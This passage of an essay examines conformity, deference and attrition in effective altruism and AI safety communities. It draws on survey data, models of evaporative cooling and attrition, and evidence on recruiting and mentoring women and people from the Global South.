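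*Doing EA Better* (January 2023), by a group of anonymous EAs, argues more generally that EAs welcome "shallow" criticism, such as technical corrections in the movement's own vocabulary, but resist "deep" criticism of its leaders or basic assumptions. Its main example is a pseudonymous entry to a 2022 criticism contest, which warned about conflicts of interest in taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried. The entry won no prize. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

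One reader asked for an example of a good deep critique that EAs had neglected. The group named the contest entry and *Democratising Risk*, and replied that other examples were bound to be scarce because people were too afraid to write them. That may be true, but the charge is difficult to test, because examples would also be scarce if there were few good objections to make. Some readers thought weak arguments were the reason EAs rejected the anti-capitalist critiques the group recommended. Another reader, who had also posted criticism under a pseudonym, said spreading power more widely in the movement would not have persuaded them to use their real name.

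People in AI safety have made similar complaints. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by FAR.AI in 2024, an interviewer asked 17 people in AI safety what mistakes the field had made. Eight said it was too insular, citing its quick dismissal of AI ethics, its distance from universities and the social sciences, and its jargon. Four said its members did not think independently enough. One of them, Alex Turner, complained of "hero worship" of a few leading thinkers, and another, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many people were deferring without realising it.

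These interviews took place between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer chose participants partly for their range of opinion, so the counts don't show how common the complaints are in the field. Not every topic came up in every interview, so the other 13 participants may have agreed with the four. The interviewer also found more opposition to standard views than expected. Seven participants found it plausible to some degree that a misaligned AI would take over, and two explicitly disagreed. People who think for themselves too little would presumably disagree less, at least when speaking to an interviewer.

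### When agreement and deference are reasonable

Agreement alone doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. Doctors agree that smoking causes lung cancer because the evidence is overwhelming, and a medical school that recruited sceptics for the sake of variety would gain nothing. Many EAs would say they came to worry about AI the same way, by studying the arguments.

People who haven't studied the arguments may still be right to accept the conclusion. *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* (2017), by Gregory Lewis, a doctor active in effective altruism, argues that people should give their own opinion no special weight merely because it is theirs. Someone who disagrees with others who are equally well informed and no less intelligent has no good reason to assume that the others are mistaken.

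The argument is stronger still when the other person knows more. Suppose a newcomer is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions and an expert about 85%, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the expert is right

(0.85 × 0.3) / (0.85 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 0.7) ≈ 71%

of the time, so the newcomer should defer. But if 21 newcomers all defer to the same expert, the group is right only 85% of the time, compared with 97% if they form independent opinions and take a vote. Deference that makes each person more accurate can make the group less so.

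Lewis's answer is to keep track of two beliefs, your own assessment of a question and the conclusion you reach after taking account of everyone else's opinion. You can act on the conclusion while telling colleagues your own assessment. In the cascade example, the third researcher would join the popular agenda but say that her own evidence favoured the other one, so nobody would mistake her choice for independent support.

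Lewis's argument doesn't justify deferring only to other EAs. He thought that EAs and rationalists too often trusted their own judgement over that of outside experts. Cremer made the same complaint and quoted him to support her case for a wider range of perspectives. If an EA defers to the movement's leaders on a subject that economists or virologists have studied for decades, modesty would require giving those specialists more weight.

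People also can't investigate everything. One commenter on the EA Forum post *Large epistemological concerns I should maybe have about EA* suggested that people form their own views on the most important questions and rely on others for the rest. Another urged people to think for themselves about alignment in particular. This seems sensible for a field with few settled results. An engineer who builds tools for a research team can take its agenda on trust, but if the people who set the agenda also take it on trust, nobody has checked it.

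Some EAs think the movement's leaders have earned this trust. In *Effective Altruism Has Very Good Epistemics*, a blogger who went to work for the EA research organisation Forethought defends the movement's reasoning. The writer used to wonder whether EAs had adopted their central ideas by imitation, and became more impressed with the leaders' decisions after getting to know them. Getting to know people is a good way to find out how carefully they reason, but it also leads people to like their colleagues and share their views, so the writer's change of mind could reflect the leaders' good judgement or the writer's own conformity.

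Criticism of the movement is often popular with its members. The EA Forum's *Community epistemic health* page lists *Doing EA Better* with 270 points and 384 comments. The forum's *Effective altruism culture* page lists a June 2022 post about power dynamics with 493 points and one about the movement's culture of deference with 154. These scores are evidence against the idea that EAs punish all criticism of themselves. They are weaker evidence about deep criticism, because members can vote only on criticism that someone dared to post, and a popular post may not lead to any change.

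### How to tell conformity from justified agreement

Further surveys of what EAs believe won't settle the dispute, because both sides can explain why EAs agree about so much. Researchers would need to find out how things other than evidence, such as who is listening, affect people's opinions.

The simplest test would be to randomly split a group in half and ask everyone the same questions, promising anonymity to one half and telling the other that funders will see their names. If the named half expressed more support for the funders' priorities, some of the apparent agreement would be conformity. This test can't detect views that people have sincerely adopted from others.

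A training programme could test whether fellows adopt their mentors' views by recording fellows' opinions on disputed questions before they meet their mentors and again at the end. Where two mentors with opposing views suited a fellow equally well, the programme could choose between them at random. If fellows moved towards whichever mentor they were assigned, at least one of the two groups would have moved away from the truth. Their mentors might have persuaded them with good arguments, but the fellows would have heard too few of the arguments on the other side.

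Researchers could also test whether outsiders who study the same arguments reach the same conclusions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a similar test in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading and discussing the arguments. At the end, the typical worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, down from 25%, while the typical sceptic still put it at about 0.1%. The disagreement therefore wasn't simply due to evidence that the sceptics hadn't seen. The two groups may have started from different assumptions about the world, or members of each may have been reluctant to abandon their own side, a kind of conformity that could affect sceptics just as much.

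Forecasts can show whether a community's shared beliefs are accurate, whatever their origin. Nobody can check a prediction about 2100 yet, but EAs and AI safety researchers also hold views about the next year or two, such as what AI systems will be able to do and which laws will pass. If they recorded their predictions privately before and after discussing them, comparing both sets with what happened would show whether discussion had made the predictions more accurate or only more similar.

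## Who leaves and why

A community can become more uniform without any members changing their minds, because people who think differently may leave. In *The People Make the Place* (1987), the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that this happens in organisations without anyone intending it. According to his attraction-selection-attrition model, people apply to organisations whose goals and staff appeal to them, and organisations hire the applicants who seem to fit. New staff who turn out not to fit are more likely to leave. Those who remain therefore come to resemble each other in personality, values and attitudes.

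People who find AI risk far-fetched seldom apply for AI safety fellowships, mentors have little reason to pick them, and fellows who lose interest in the subject will look for other work. Each of these decisions is sensible, but together they leave the field with few people who doubt its premises.

In 1998 Schneider and three colleagues compared the personalities of about 13,000 managers from 142 American organisations. Managers in the same organisation were more alike than chance would explain. This fits the model, but the data came from a single point in time, so they can't show how much of the similarity arose because misfits left and how much because misfits never applied or weren't hired.

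### Evaporative cooling

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, suggested in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007) that the members with the most doubts leave a group first after a failed prophecy or a scandal, so the average belief among those who remain is stronger than before. He compared this to the way physicists cool a cloud of atoms by letting the fastest ones escape, which lowers the average energy of the rest.

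For example, suppose ten people put the probability that their group's central claim is true at 30%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 70%, 80%, 80%, 90%, 90% and 90%. The average is 71%. Suppose also that anyone more than 15 points below the average feels out of place and leaves. The people at 30% and 50% leave, which raises the average to about 79%. The person at 60% is now more than 15 points below the average and leaves too. The remaining seven have an average of 81%, and the standard deviation of the group's estimates has fallen from 19 points to 8. An outsider might think the members had talked each other into greater confidence, even though nobody changed their estimate.

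In practice the two processes can reinforce each other, since people who stay hear fewer objections once the doubters have gone.

Yudkowsky's evidence is anecdotal. When the novelist Ayn Rand's affair with her associate Nathaniel Branden came to light, many of her followers left with him, and the institute named after her is reportedly more fanatical than the original circle. On a mailing list Yudkowsky belonged to, a few social democrats insulted the libertarians until most of the libertarians left, and the list moved to the left. He also cited *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 study of a group that expected flying saucers to rescue it from a flood. One member walked out as soon as the saucer failed to land. But Thomas Kelly's *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025) argues from newly opened archives that the whole group soon dissolved and its leader recanted, so it is a poor example of a group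 whose faith grew stronger.

The idea is older than Yudkowsky's name for it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Evaporative cooling of group beliefs current example* credited it to the political theorist Russell Hardin. It assumes that a shock drives away the doubters, which may not be true. A scandal might instead do the most harm to the people who trusted the leaders most, and if they left, the group would become more moderate.

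In December 2022, a month after FTX collapsed, an EA Forum post claimed in its title that EA was probably undergoing evaporative cooling. Checking this would require knowing who left and what they believed.

### How small gaps compound

Attrition can also change a community slowly, with no shock at all. Suppose that 100 people join every year, 35 of them women, and that 20% of the women and 15% of the men leave each year. The number of women stops changing when 20% of it equals 35, which happens at 175. The number of men levels off at 65/0.15, or about 433. Women's share of the members is then

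175 / (175 + 433) ≈ 29%

In the long run, women's share depends on the ratio between the two leaving rates, not on how high they are, so rates of 4% and 3% would also produce 29%. A gap of one percentage point therefore matters more when few people leave. With rates of 2% and 1%, women's share would settle at 21%.

Growth hides part of the effect, because a growing community has a larger proportion of recent members. If the number of entrants rose by 20% a year, women would make up 32% of members. Once the growth stopped, their share would fall towards 29%, even if men and women kept joining and leaving in the same proportions as before. The same arithmetic applies to any other trait, including doubts about the community's main priorities.

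Attendance records from London show a gap of this kind. *Why do EA events attract more men than women?*, a write-up of 2018 research, gives the number of events each person attended over about two years. The table below totals its figures.

| Events attended | Men | Women | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 681 | 601 | 47% |
| At least 2 | 208 | 120 | 37% |
| At least 4 | 94 | 37 | 28% |
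| At least 7 | 44 | 12 | 21% |

Nearly as many women as men came once. At each later step, women were about two thirds as likely as men to go on to the next level of attendance, and by the last row men outnumbered them almost four to one. The gap at the first step, where 31% of the men and 20% of the women came back, is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the later steps involve far fewer people.

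People who first came near the end of the period had little time to return, so if the share of women among newcomers had recently risen, the gap would look larger than it was. Someone who stopped going to events in London may have stayed involved in other ways. Wise (2025) adds in *History of diversity efforts and trends in EA* that women and men were about equally likely to go to talks and reading groups there, but women were much less likely to go to socials and strategy meetings. Some of the women may have liked the ideas but not wanted to go to social events.

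### What the Effective Altruism Survey can show about departures

After the 2024 survey, one reader suspected that many left-wing people had left EA because of its scandals. In response, Rethink Priorities checked how many of its 2022 respondents it could find again. It could match people only if they took the later survey and either logged in or gave the same email address.

| Political view in 2022 | Respondents | Not matched in 2024 |
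|---|---|---|
| Left | 1,013 | 77% |
| Centre-left | 1,083 | 73% |
| Centre | 210 | 74% |
| Centre-right | 61 | 85% |
| Right | 18 | 83% |
| Libertarian | 152 | 72% |

Rethink Priorities concluded that left-wing respondents were not especially likely to have dropped out, but that those on the right might be. The evidence about the right is limited. Of the 79 people in the two right-of-centre groups, 67 went unmatched. At the rate for people from the left to the centre, about 59 would have, which is eight fewer. The gap between the left and the centre-left is smaller, at nearly five points, but it is at least as hard to attribute to chance because each group has over 1,000 people.

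Most of the unmatched people have probably not left, since some skipped the 2024 survey and others used a different email address. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* estimated that about 60% of EAs were still involved after four or five years, but matching by email address suggested only about 16%. The table would still be informative if people of every political view were equally likely to skip the survey or change their address, but nobody knows whether they are.

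The larger share of women among recent joiners could reflect better recruitment of women or higher attrition among them. In a hypothetical community where women are always 35% of entrants, and 20% of women and 15% of men leave each year, women make up 28% of the remaining members who joined five years ago and 23% of those who joined ten years ago. A survey would find the same percentages in a community where men and women leave at the same rate, but women's share of entrants rose from 23% ten years ago to 28% five years ago and 35% this year.

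Distinguishing the two explanations would require following the same cohort through successive surveys. If women's share of the people who joined in 2016 kept falling, women would be leaving faster than men, or at least ceasing to answer the survey faster. If it stayed level, recruitment of women would have improved. Wise remarks that the newest cohort's better gender balance might fade if retention is lower for women.

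Rethink Priorities promised to examine the question in a later post. Its later analysis of satisfaction and retention in the 2024 data measures retention by how likely people thought they were to stay, so it doesn't settle the question. On a scale from 1 to 7, men averaged 5.58 and everyone else 5.41. The difference is statistically significant but small, and it held after controlling for engagement, age and other factors. White and non-white respondents gave almost identical answers.

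Cognitive diversity would shrink if EAs with unpopular priorities left, but the 2024 answers give little sign that they were about to. Respondents who gave AI risk a high priority were more satisfied with the community than those who gave it a low one, though they were hardly more likely to expect to stay. Those who gave climate change a high priority were somewhat less likely to expect to stay. The answers do not include people who had already left.

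### Reasons for leaving or withdrawing

*Retention in EA*, a 2021 series of posts, estimates that 20% of the roughly 2,000 most engaged EAs drop out within five years. Figures for other groups range from 14-26% for vegetarians to 54% for highly involved members of a Southern Baptist megachurch's youth ministry.

Ben Todd, a co-founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated the dropout rate at 10% for people who were highly engaged, enthusiastic and socially integrated, and at 30% for engaged people who were not socially integrated. If he is roughly right, friendships may do a lot to keep people in the movement, but people who plan to stay also have more reason to make friends.

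For the same series, a staff member at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs EA Global and supports local groups, asked roughly 20 people why others had left. Eleven mentioned people who couldn't find a way to contribute, seven mentioned major life events, and five mentioned burnout or poor mental health. Five mentioned cultural fit and four mentioned conflicts between people, but only one mentioned disagreement over causes.

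This may be weaker evidence against the idea that EA drives out dissenters than it seems, because the interviewees were describing other people's motives, and those who left may not have told them everything. The categories may also include people who left over disagreements. A researcher who can't get funding for an unfashionable agenda would count as having failed to find a way to contribute, and "cultural fit" could mean anything from a dislike of long debates to a rejection of the movement's basic assumptions.

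More recent figures come from Moss, Elsey and Sleegers (2024), in *Updates on community health survey results*. Rethink Priorities surveyed 398 EAs between December 2023 and January 2024 and invited them to give reasons for being dissatisfied with the community. Among the 304 who answered, these were the most common reasons that people called very important:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| How the community prioritises causes | 22% |
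| Leadership | 20% |
| Justice, equity, inclusion and diversity | 19% |
| Scandals | 18% |
| Too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism | 16% |

When less important reasons are also counted, diversity and inclusion was the most common reason, appearing in 38% of answers. This includes about 2% of all answers, in which respondents objected that the community paid too much attention to the subject. Respondents also mentioned groupthink and unwarranted deference, which were grouped with overconfidence and other faults of reasoning.

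In the same survey, 39% said they were less engaged than a year earlier and 29% said they were more engaged. Much of the withdrawal was mild. Although 31% had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its ideas, only 5.5% had stopped going to events and 4.3% had stopped working on EA projects. Most of these changes were common only among people whose satisfaction was below the midpoint of the scale. This is consistent with unhappy members drifting away, but people who had left completely were unlikely to see the survey. The survey also can't show which complaint, if any, made someone withdraw. Moss and colleagues found no obvious pattern linking particular complaints to lower satisfaction.

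In the comments, Moss pointed out that the people remaining from older cohorts are the least satisfied, whereas they should be the most satisfied if the main process were dissatisfied people leaving and contented ones staying. In the 2024 Effective Altruism Survey, average satisfaction was 6.25 out of 10 among respondents who had joined before 2010 and 7.55 among those who joined in 2024. Dissatisfied people may still leave faster than contented ones, if disillusionment among those who stay lowers the average more than the departures raise it. Moss acknowledged that the earliest members may also have been less satisfied from the beginning.

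### Women's experiences and reports of harassment

The women in the London focus groups did not think their sex much affected how often they came. One group had four men and the other had three women, including the organiser, all of them among the most regular attendees. Both groups came for the ideas, the company and help with their careers, and both complained about the time it took and about feeling ill-informed. The women mentioned some harassment, such as clumsy advances, but stressed that EA was no worse than other places. They did find that people in EA took feminism much less for granted than people in other circles. The groups did not include women who had come once or twice and disliked it, and the organiser recommended interviewing women who had stopped coming.

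Between 2017 and 2022, Wise interviewed women who had worked for one of four organisations with especially homogeneous staff, or had turned down a job there. Some found it discouraging when people took them for visitors or for operations staff, who handle administration. Others said that speaking up felt riskier as one of very few women, since people might judge all women by their mistakes. That worry could keep an unusual opinion out of a discussion even if the person who holds it never leaves.

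In a February 2023 TIME article, seven women connected to EA described misconduct ranging from harassment to sexual assault. The EA Forum post *EA sexual harassment and abuse* quotes Keerthana Gopalakrishnan's account. She said that men at informal EA gatherings had tried three times in one year to persuade her to join polyamorous groups, and had shamed or pressured her when she refused. She said they presented polyamory as more enlightened and rational than monogamy.

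CEA's community health team replied that TIME's article on harassment in EA did not accurately convey how the team or the wider community reacts to it. One of the men TIME described without naming then identified himself publicly. Neither the article nor the reply shows how common harassment is in EA compared with similar communities, or how many women have left because of it.

Two projects later that year could have helped answer these questions. In the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Plans for investigating and improving the experience of women*, staff said they were open to finding that things were really bad or not all that bad. The project drew on surveys, feedback from events and about 40 interviews with women and non-binary people. According to Wise, CEA shared the results with organisers and employers in 2023 but had not published them as of March 2025. Rethink Priorities' *Announcing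 surveys on community health causes and harassment* also invited people to take a separate survey on harassment, which was to close on 1 January 2024. The post on the community health results does not report the harassment survey's findings.

In the data Wise does give, women and non-binary people who attended EA Global in 2023 rated how welcome they felt at 4.46 out of 5, compared with 4.56 for men, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is fairly reassuring, but people who felt unwelcome at an earlier conference may not have come to this one.

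Complaints have continued. *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, a February 2026 post by someone who worked at CEA, describes harassment by a colleague, two independent legal reviews and a settlement. It also criticises the culture of CEA and of EA more broadly. This is one party's account of one case, so it is weak evidence of how often harassment happens.

### Why women leave faculty posts

Researchers can use university employment records to study academic departures without relying on survey responses. In *Gender and retention patterns among U.S. faculty* (2023), Katie Spoon and colleagues followed 245,270 tenured and tenure-track professors in PhD-granting American departments. Women were more likely than men to leave at every career age. The gap was widest among tenured professors, at less prestigious universities and outside science and engineering.

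Each year, female assistant professors were about 6% more likely to leave than male ones, and female full professors about 19% more likely. These are relative differences, so if 5% of male full professors left in a year, about 6% of female ones would. In the simple model used above, if women were half of new appointments and left at a 10% higher rate than men, their share of the faculty would settle at 47.6%. Attrition on this scale can't be the main reason a field has very few women.

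Spoon and colleagues also surveyed professors about their reasons for leaving. Women were more likely than men to feel pushed out of a job and less likely to feel drawn to a better one. Women who had left or considered leaving cited problems with workplace climate, such as poor leadership, discrimination and a feeling of not belonging, more often than work-life balance.

Men and women gave different reasons for leaving, even in fields and at career stages where they left at the same rate. Equal rates of leaving are therefore weak evidence of equal treatment, and so is the small gender gap in how long EAs expect to stay. However, people explaining why they left may omit reasons that reflect badly on them.

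Abdulsalam and colleagues surveyed people in AI about their workplaces between November 2023 and March 2024 and received 796 complete responses. They found large disparities in their experiences, with disabled employees reporting worse conditions than others. Respondents could also say whether colleagues valued their perspective when it differed. The survey recruited heavily through organisations for under-represented groups. It ran only once, so it can't show whether people who felt ignored later left.

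### How to find out whether conformity drives people out

None of this evidence shows that pressure to conform causes people to leave EA or AI safety. The complaints about groupthink and the reports of poor cultural fit are compatible with that explanation, but no study described here recorded what people believed when they joined, how much pressure they were under, and whether they later left.

A training programme could begin by having an outside researcher record newcomers' views on disputed questions in private. The researcher would then use public information about their jobs to follow everyone for several years, including those who stop answering emails. If people whose views were far from the group's average left sooner than others with similar skills, Schneider's model would hold for attrition in this field.

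Even that would not show that conformity was responsible. Someone who concludes that AI risk is overblown has a good reason to work on something else, even if colleagues treat them kindly. To separate disagreement from pressure, the programme would have to vary the pressure, for example by randomly assigning newcomers either to groups that discuss things as usual or to groups that collect everyone's opinions anonymously before discussion. If pressure drives dissenters out, the difference in departure rates between dissenters and others should be smaller in the groups that collect opinions anonymously.

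Such a study would need to be large. Suppose that 20% of dissenters and 15% of other people leave each year. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference after one year, the study would need about 900 people in each group. After five years, when the gap in total departures has grown to almost 12 percentage points, about 270 in each group would be enough. Testing whether anonymous discussion removes the gap would take about 2,200 people in all, even if it removed the gap completely. MATS had supported a little over 500 researchers when it reported its total on the EA Forum, so several programmes would have to take part.

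Interviews would cost much less than a large experiment. An outsider could ask people who left, and similar people who stayed, whether they had ever hidden an opinion from colleagues and what happened when they expressed one. If both groups gave similar answers, the experiment would probably not be worth the money.

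## Recruiting and keeping under-represented groups

Demographic diversity has almost no average effect on team performance. But some reasons for recruiting more women, or more people from poor countries, would hold even if the effect were zero.

### Fairness, legitimacy and lost talent

An organisation treats people unfairly if it turns down or drives away people who could do the work as well as those it keeps. That would be wrong even if its research didn't suffer. Fairness in this sense requires equal treatment but not equal numbers. Men and women met the mentors' standard at MATS at nearly the same rate, so the mostly male intake is not evidence that the mentors chose unfairly, although something unfair may have happened before anyone applied.

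Legitimacy matters when a few people make decisions that affect everyone. A catastrophe caused by AI would harm people in Nairobi and São Paulo who had no say in the research agendas and policies meant to prevent it. This is a reason to want grantmakers and government advisers to resemble the world's population, but it hardly applies to an engineer who debugs interpretability tools. Recruitment alone also can't provide much legitimacy, because if a Californian foundation hires a Kenyan grantmaker, other Kenyans still can't choose or remove her.

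The argument from lost talent is easier to quantify. Suppose a field has 100 places and 10,000 potential applicants, whose ability follows a bell curve. If selectors could identify the best 100 without error, those 100 would average about 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. If 5,000 more people with the same distribution of ability applied, that average would rise to about 2.80. About 33 of the 100 would be newcomers, who would average 0.4 standard deviations higher than the people they displaced.

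If the added group's average ability were a quarter of a standard deviation lower, the gain would halve, with the best 100 averaging 2.73. Errors in selection also reduce the gain. If selectors' scores correlate at 0.5 with ability, the average ability of those chosen rises only from 1.33 to 1.40. Raising that correlation to 0.525 would produce the same increase without any new applicants.

A field that is short of people gains more than these averages suggest. If it could employ everyone above the original cut-off, it would get 150 people from the larger pool instead of 100. The same calculation supports recruiting from any neglected group, including older people and graduates of little-known universities.

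The share of US doctors and lawyers who were white men fell from 94% in 1960 to 62% in 2010. Using an economic model, Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues estimated in 2019 that women and black men's better access to occupations that suited their abilities explained 20% to 40% of the growth in US market output per person over that period.

### Where people hear about the work

In the 2024 Effective Altruism Survey, about a quarter of women had first heard of EA from someone they knew, compared with 15% of men. *EA Survey 2022* also found a gap, with figures of 30.2% for women and non-binary people together and 18.4% for men. Men were more likely to have discovered EA through blogs and podcasts. Combining the 2024 percentages with the overall gender balance gives a rough estimate of women's share of the men and women who came through each source.

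| First heard of EA through | Women's share |
|---|---|
| Personal contact | 39% |
| Local or university group | 38% |
| 80,000 Hours | 34% |
| Podcast | 17% |
| LessWrong | 15% |
| The blog Astral Codex Ten | 12% |

An organisation that advertises only on LessWrong can expect mostly male applicants, however it words the advertisement. Non-white respondents were more likely than white respondents to have first heard of EA through 80,000 Hours (22.4% vs. 13.4%) or an EA group (11.6% vs. 7.5%), and twice as likely to say that EA's online courses had helped them get involved.

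These figures cover only people who were still interested enough to take the survey. A podcast might reach as many women as men but keep fewer women interested. The survey also overstates the importance of 80,000 Hours, which referred many of the respondents. Without those respondents, the share who first heard of EA through 80,000 Hours falls from 15.8% to 11.5%.

Personal contacts bring in a relatively high share of women, but an organisation that fills posts through its staff's contacts may still get mostly men. Lori Beaman and colleagues tested this by asking applicants for interviewer jobs at a research organisation in Malawi to refer someone they knew. Men who could choose anyone referred few women, but men were able to find qualified women when asked specifically for them. A mostly male organisation could likewise ask its staff to suggest women as well as whoever comes to mind first.

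### What advertisements say

Emilio Castilla and Hye Jin Rho concluded in 2023 that changing words often thought to put women off, such as "competitive" and "dominant", had a negligible effect on who applied for jobs. The content of the message seems to matter more. In an experiment for the police in Chattanooga, Tennessee, Elizabeth Linos sent residents postcards that gave different reasons to apply. Appeals to public service had no effect, while messages about the job's challenge or its career benefits roughly tripled the chance that someone applied, with particularly strong effects among women and people of colour. Advertisements for AI safety jobs that stress the work's importance may likewise repeat what readers already believe.

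People may also stay away because they assume that people like them don't succeed. Lucía Del Carpio and Maria Guadalupe tested a way to counter this assumption when recruiting women from low-income backgrounds in Peru and Mexico for a five-month coding course. Some potential applicants saw an ordinary invitation, while others also read about a successful female graduate, the pay they could expect and the network of women they would join. The added information doubled application rates. Like an AI safety fellowship, the course offers a way into a mostly male technical field, though many women who consider applying to MATS already have technical training.

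Equal-opportunity statements in job advertisements can discourage the people they are meant to attract. Andreas Leibbrandt and John List randomly added such a statement to advertisements that about 2,500 people saw. It made members of racial minorities less likely to apply, especially in cities with white majorities. A follow-up survey suggested that they feared the employer wanted them for appearances (tokenism). A vague statement of goodwill may be worse than none, but the women in the Peruvian experiment received something more concrete.

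### Choosing among applicants

Selectors may favour applicants who remind them of themselves, or reward polish that only some people had the chance to acquire. Changing the criteria can help, and a more accurate method can also exclude fewer people. In a 2022 review of hiring research, Paul Sackett and colleagues found that structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions and is scored in the same way, had a correlation of 0.42 with job performance, compared with 0.31 for tests of cognitive ability. The gap between black and white applicants was also much larger on those tests than in structured interviews.

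Masking applications, by removing names and other clues to identity, helps a group only if selectors are biased against it. In a French trial, Luc Behaghel and colleagues randomly gave employers either anonymous or ordinary CVs. Applicants who had immigrant backgrounds or lived in deprived areas had about a 1 in 10 chance of an interview when their CV was ordinary and 1 in 22 when it was anonymous. The employers had volunteered for the trial, and many were probably inclined to overlook gaps in a disadvantaged applicant's record, which they couldn't do when the CV hid who was disadvantaged.

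Masking applicants' names has had better results in astronomy. After reviewers of Hubble Space Telescope proposals stopped seeing names in 2018, women's success rate (8.7%) exceeded men's (8.0%) for the first time in many years. Success rates vary from year to year, though, so masking may not have caused the change. At MATS, masking would probably have changed little, at least for gender, because men's and women's pass rates were so similar.

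### Mentors

A newcomer with no friends in a field may not know which problems are worth working on, whom to ask for advice or whether her difficulties are normal. The American Economic Association's CeMENT workshop, which lasts two days (Princeton SPIA, 2020), introduces female assistant professors to senior women in their specialty. The organisers admitted applicants at random, so they could later compare those who attended with those who were not admitted.

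Ginther, Currie and colleagues (2020), in *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?*, report that women who attended the mentoring workshops were more likely to stay in academia and to have tenure at a university ranked in the world's top 30 or 50 for economics. The same team's interim analysis had found that, five years after the first workshop, participants averaged three more publications than the control group and were 25 percentage points more likely to have published in a leading journal. Ginther and Na, in *Does Mentoring Increase the Collaboration Networks of Female Economists?*, found that participants also gained three more co-authors before tenure, which may partly explain why they published more.

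The workshops are the best evidence that a short, cheap programme can help women stay in research, but they don't show that the mentors had to be women, since every workshop used female mentors. Dennehy and Dasgupta (2017), in *Female peer mentors early in college increase women's positive academic experiences*, tested this by randomly assigning about 150 female engineering students to a female mentor, a male mentor or none. The mentors, who were older students, met each newcomer four times for an hour, according to the British Psychological Society's *Female peer mentors have long-lasting positive impact on female STEM students*.

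By the end of the first year, all the women with female mentors were still studying engineering, compared with 82% of those with male mentors and 89% of those with none. The What Works Clearinghouse's *Female peer mentors early in college increase women's positive academic experiences* (2021), a US government review, gave the trial its highest rating for design, but the groups were small. Each had about 50 women, so the 11% without mentors who left were only five or six people. The difference between having a female mentor and having none falls just short of statistical significance if five left, and just reaches significance if six did. The evidence for a difference between female and male mentors is stronger. A later paper followed the same students until a year after graduation and still found benefits from having had a female mentor.

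Very few MATS mentors in early 2024 were women, so giving every female fellow a female mentor would have overloaded those mentors. Women who had recently finished the fellowship could also mentor female fellows, since the engineering students' mentors were only a few years ahead of the students.

### Magnify Mentoring and Athena

Magnify Mentoring matches people from under-represented groups who want high-impact careers with experienced mentors, usually for an hour or more each month for six months. *Magnify Mentoring* (KMF, 2025) reports that the programme had 210 mentors and 203 mentees in 2024-25, and that mentees rated it 8.87 out of 10 on average. Among survey respondents, there were 24 changes of plan and ten cases of faster progress. If all 34 involved different mentees, that is about one in six of all mentees. The post doesn't give the survey's response rate or compare mentees with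 applicants who did not get a mentor.

The programme is still running. Its summer 2025 round was mainly for people from poorer countries, low-income households and under-represented ethnic groups, and it invited women, non-binary and trans people to apply by the end of March 2026.

Athena is a smaller programme for women in technical AI safety. Its first round had 13 fellows and 12 mentors and included a week-long retreat in Oxford. Some fellows later joined MATS. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, asked the founder, Claire Short, how many would have done so without Athena. She replied that she hadn't asked participants this directly. Ten of the 12 who answered a related question believed that Athena would offer advantages they couldn't find elsewhere, but this measures their expectations rather than what they gained. *AI Alignment Mentorship Program for Women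 (Fall 2025)* advertised a ten-week remote round with a retreat, but Athena does not appear to have advertised a round for 2026.

The programme's launch also showed the risk of justifying such programmes by citing studies of diverse teams' performance. A commenter on *Announcing Athena* called the cited studies dubious and said it would be more convincing to argue that some women prefer women-only programmes. Another suggested the simpler argument that AI safety needs "everyone we can get". Short replied that she regretted emphasising the studies, because the programme was based mainly on interviews with women in alignment and EA, some of whom were thinking of leaving.

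### Programmes in Latin America, Africa and Asia

People outside North America and Europe face further obstacles, such as visas, travel costs and having nobody nearby who works on the subject. Regional programmes bring the training to them.

Condor Camp ran week-long residential camps for Brazilian students. Its *AI Safety Camp South Africa* reports that 32% of the students it surveyed had moved towards a career in AI safety, 23% had done some research and 4% held positions in the field. About 70% of participants replied, and the others may have been less successful. At the latest Brazilian camp, 82% thought they would probably not have achieved similar results without it, though people are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done.

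In November 2024 it held a camp for 24 people in South Africa that cost about $61,000. A third of the participants later applied for entry-level positions, and two reached the later stages. Participants also founded AI safety groups at two universities. During the camp, the number who saw lack of knowledge as an obstacle fell from 15 to 8, while the number who saw lack of money as one rose from 5 to 10. Money apparently became their main worry once they knew what a career in AI safety involved.

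Condor Camp and the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City have since wound down, according to *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a Brazilian researcher's map of the region. It describes a hub in Buenos Aires as the most established remaining community, with a couple of hundred members and a six-month scholarship. It also raises a problem of legitimacy, since local institutions may see the work as someone else's agenda when American philanthropists with ties to EA fund nearly every programme. The map's estimate that the main funder gave roughly $800,000 across the region seems too low, since Open Philanthropy lists two grants to Condor Camp alone totalling about $954,000.

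Some people have continued this work without permanent institutions. In 2026, Apart Research organised a hackathon with hubs across Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Gelves (2026), in *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, reports that 14 of the 16 participants who answered a survey were trying to move into AI safety, but advises readers to treat this result with caution. *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* (Montalvo, Valdivia and colleagues, 2026) describes similar events. *Carreras con Impacto*, a report on a mentoring programme for Latin American students, lists Jose Gelvez, a co-founder of a Colombian AI safety group, among the programme's alumni. He is probably the Bogotá organiser, in which case the programme trained someone who went on to recruit others.

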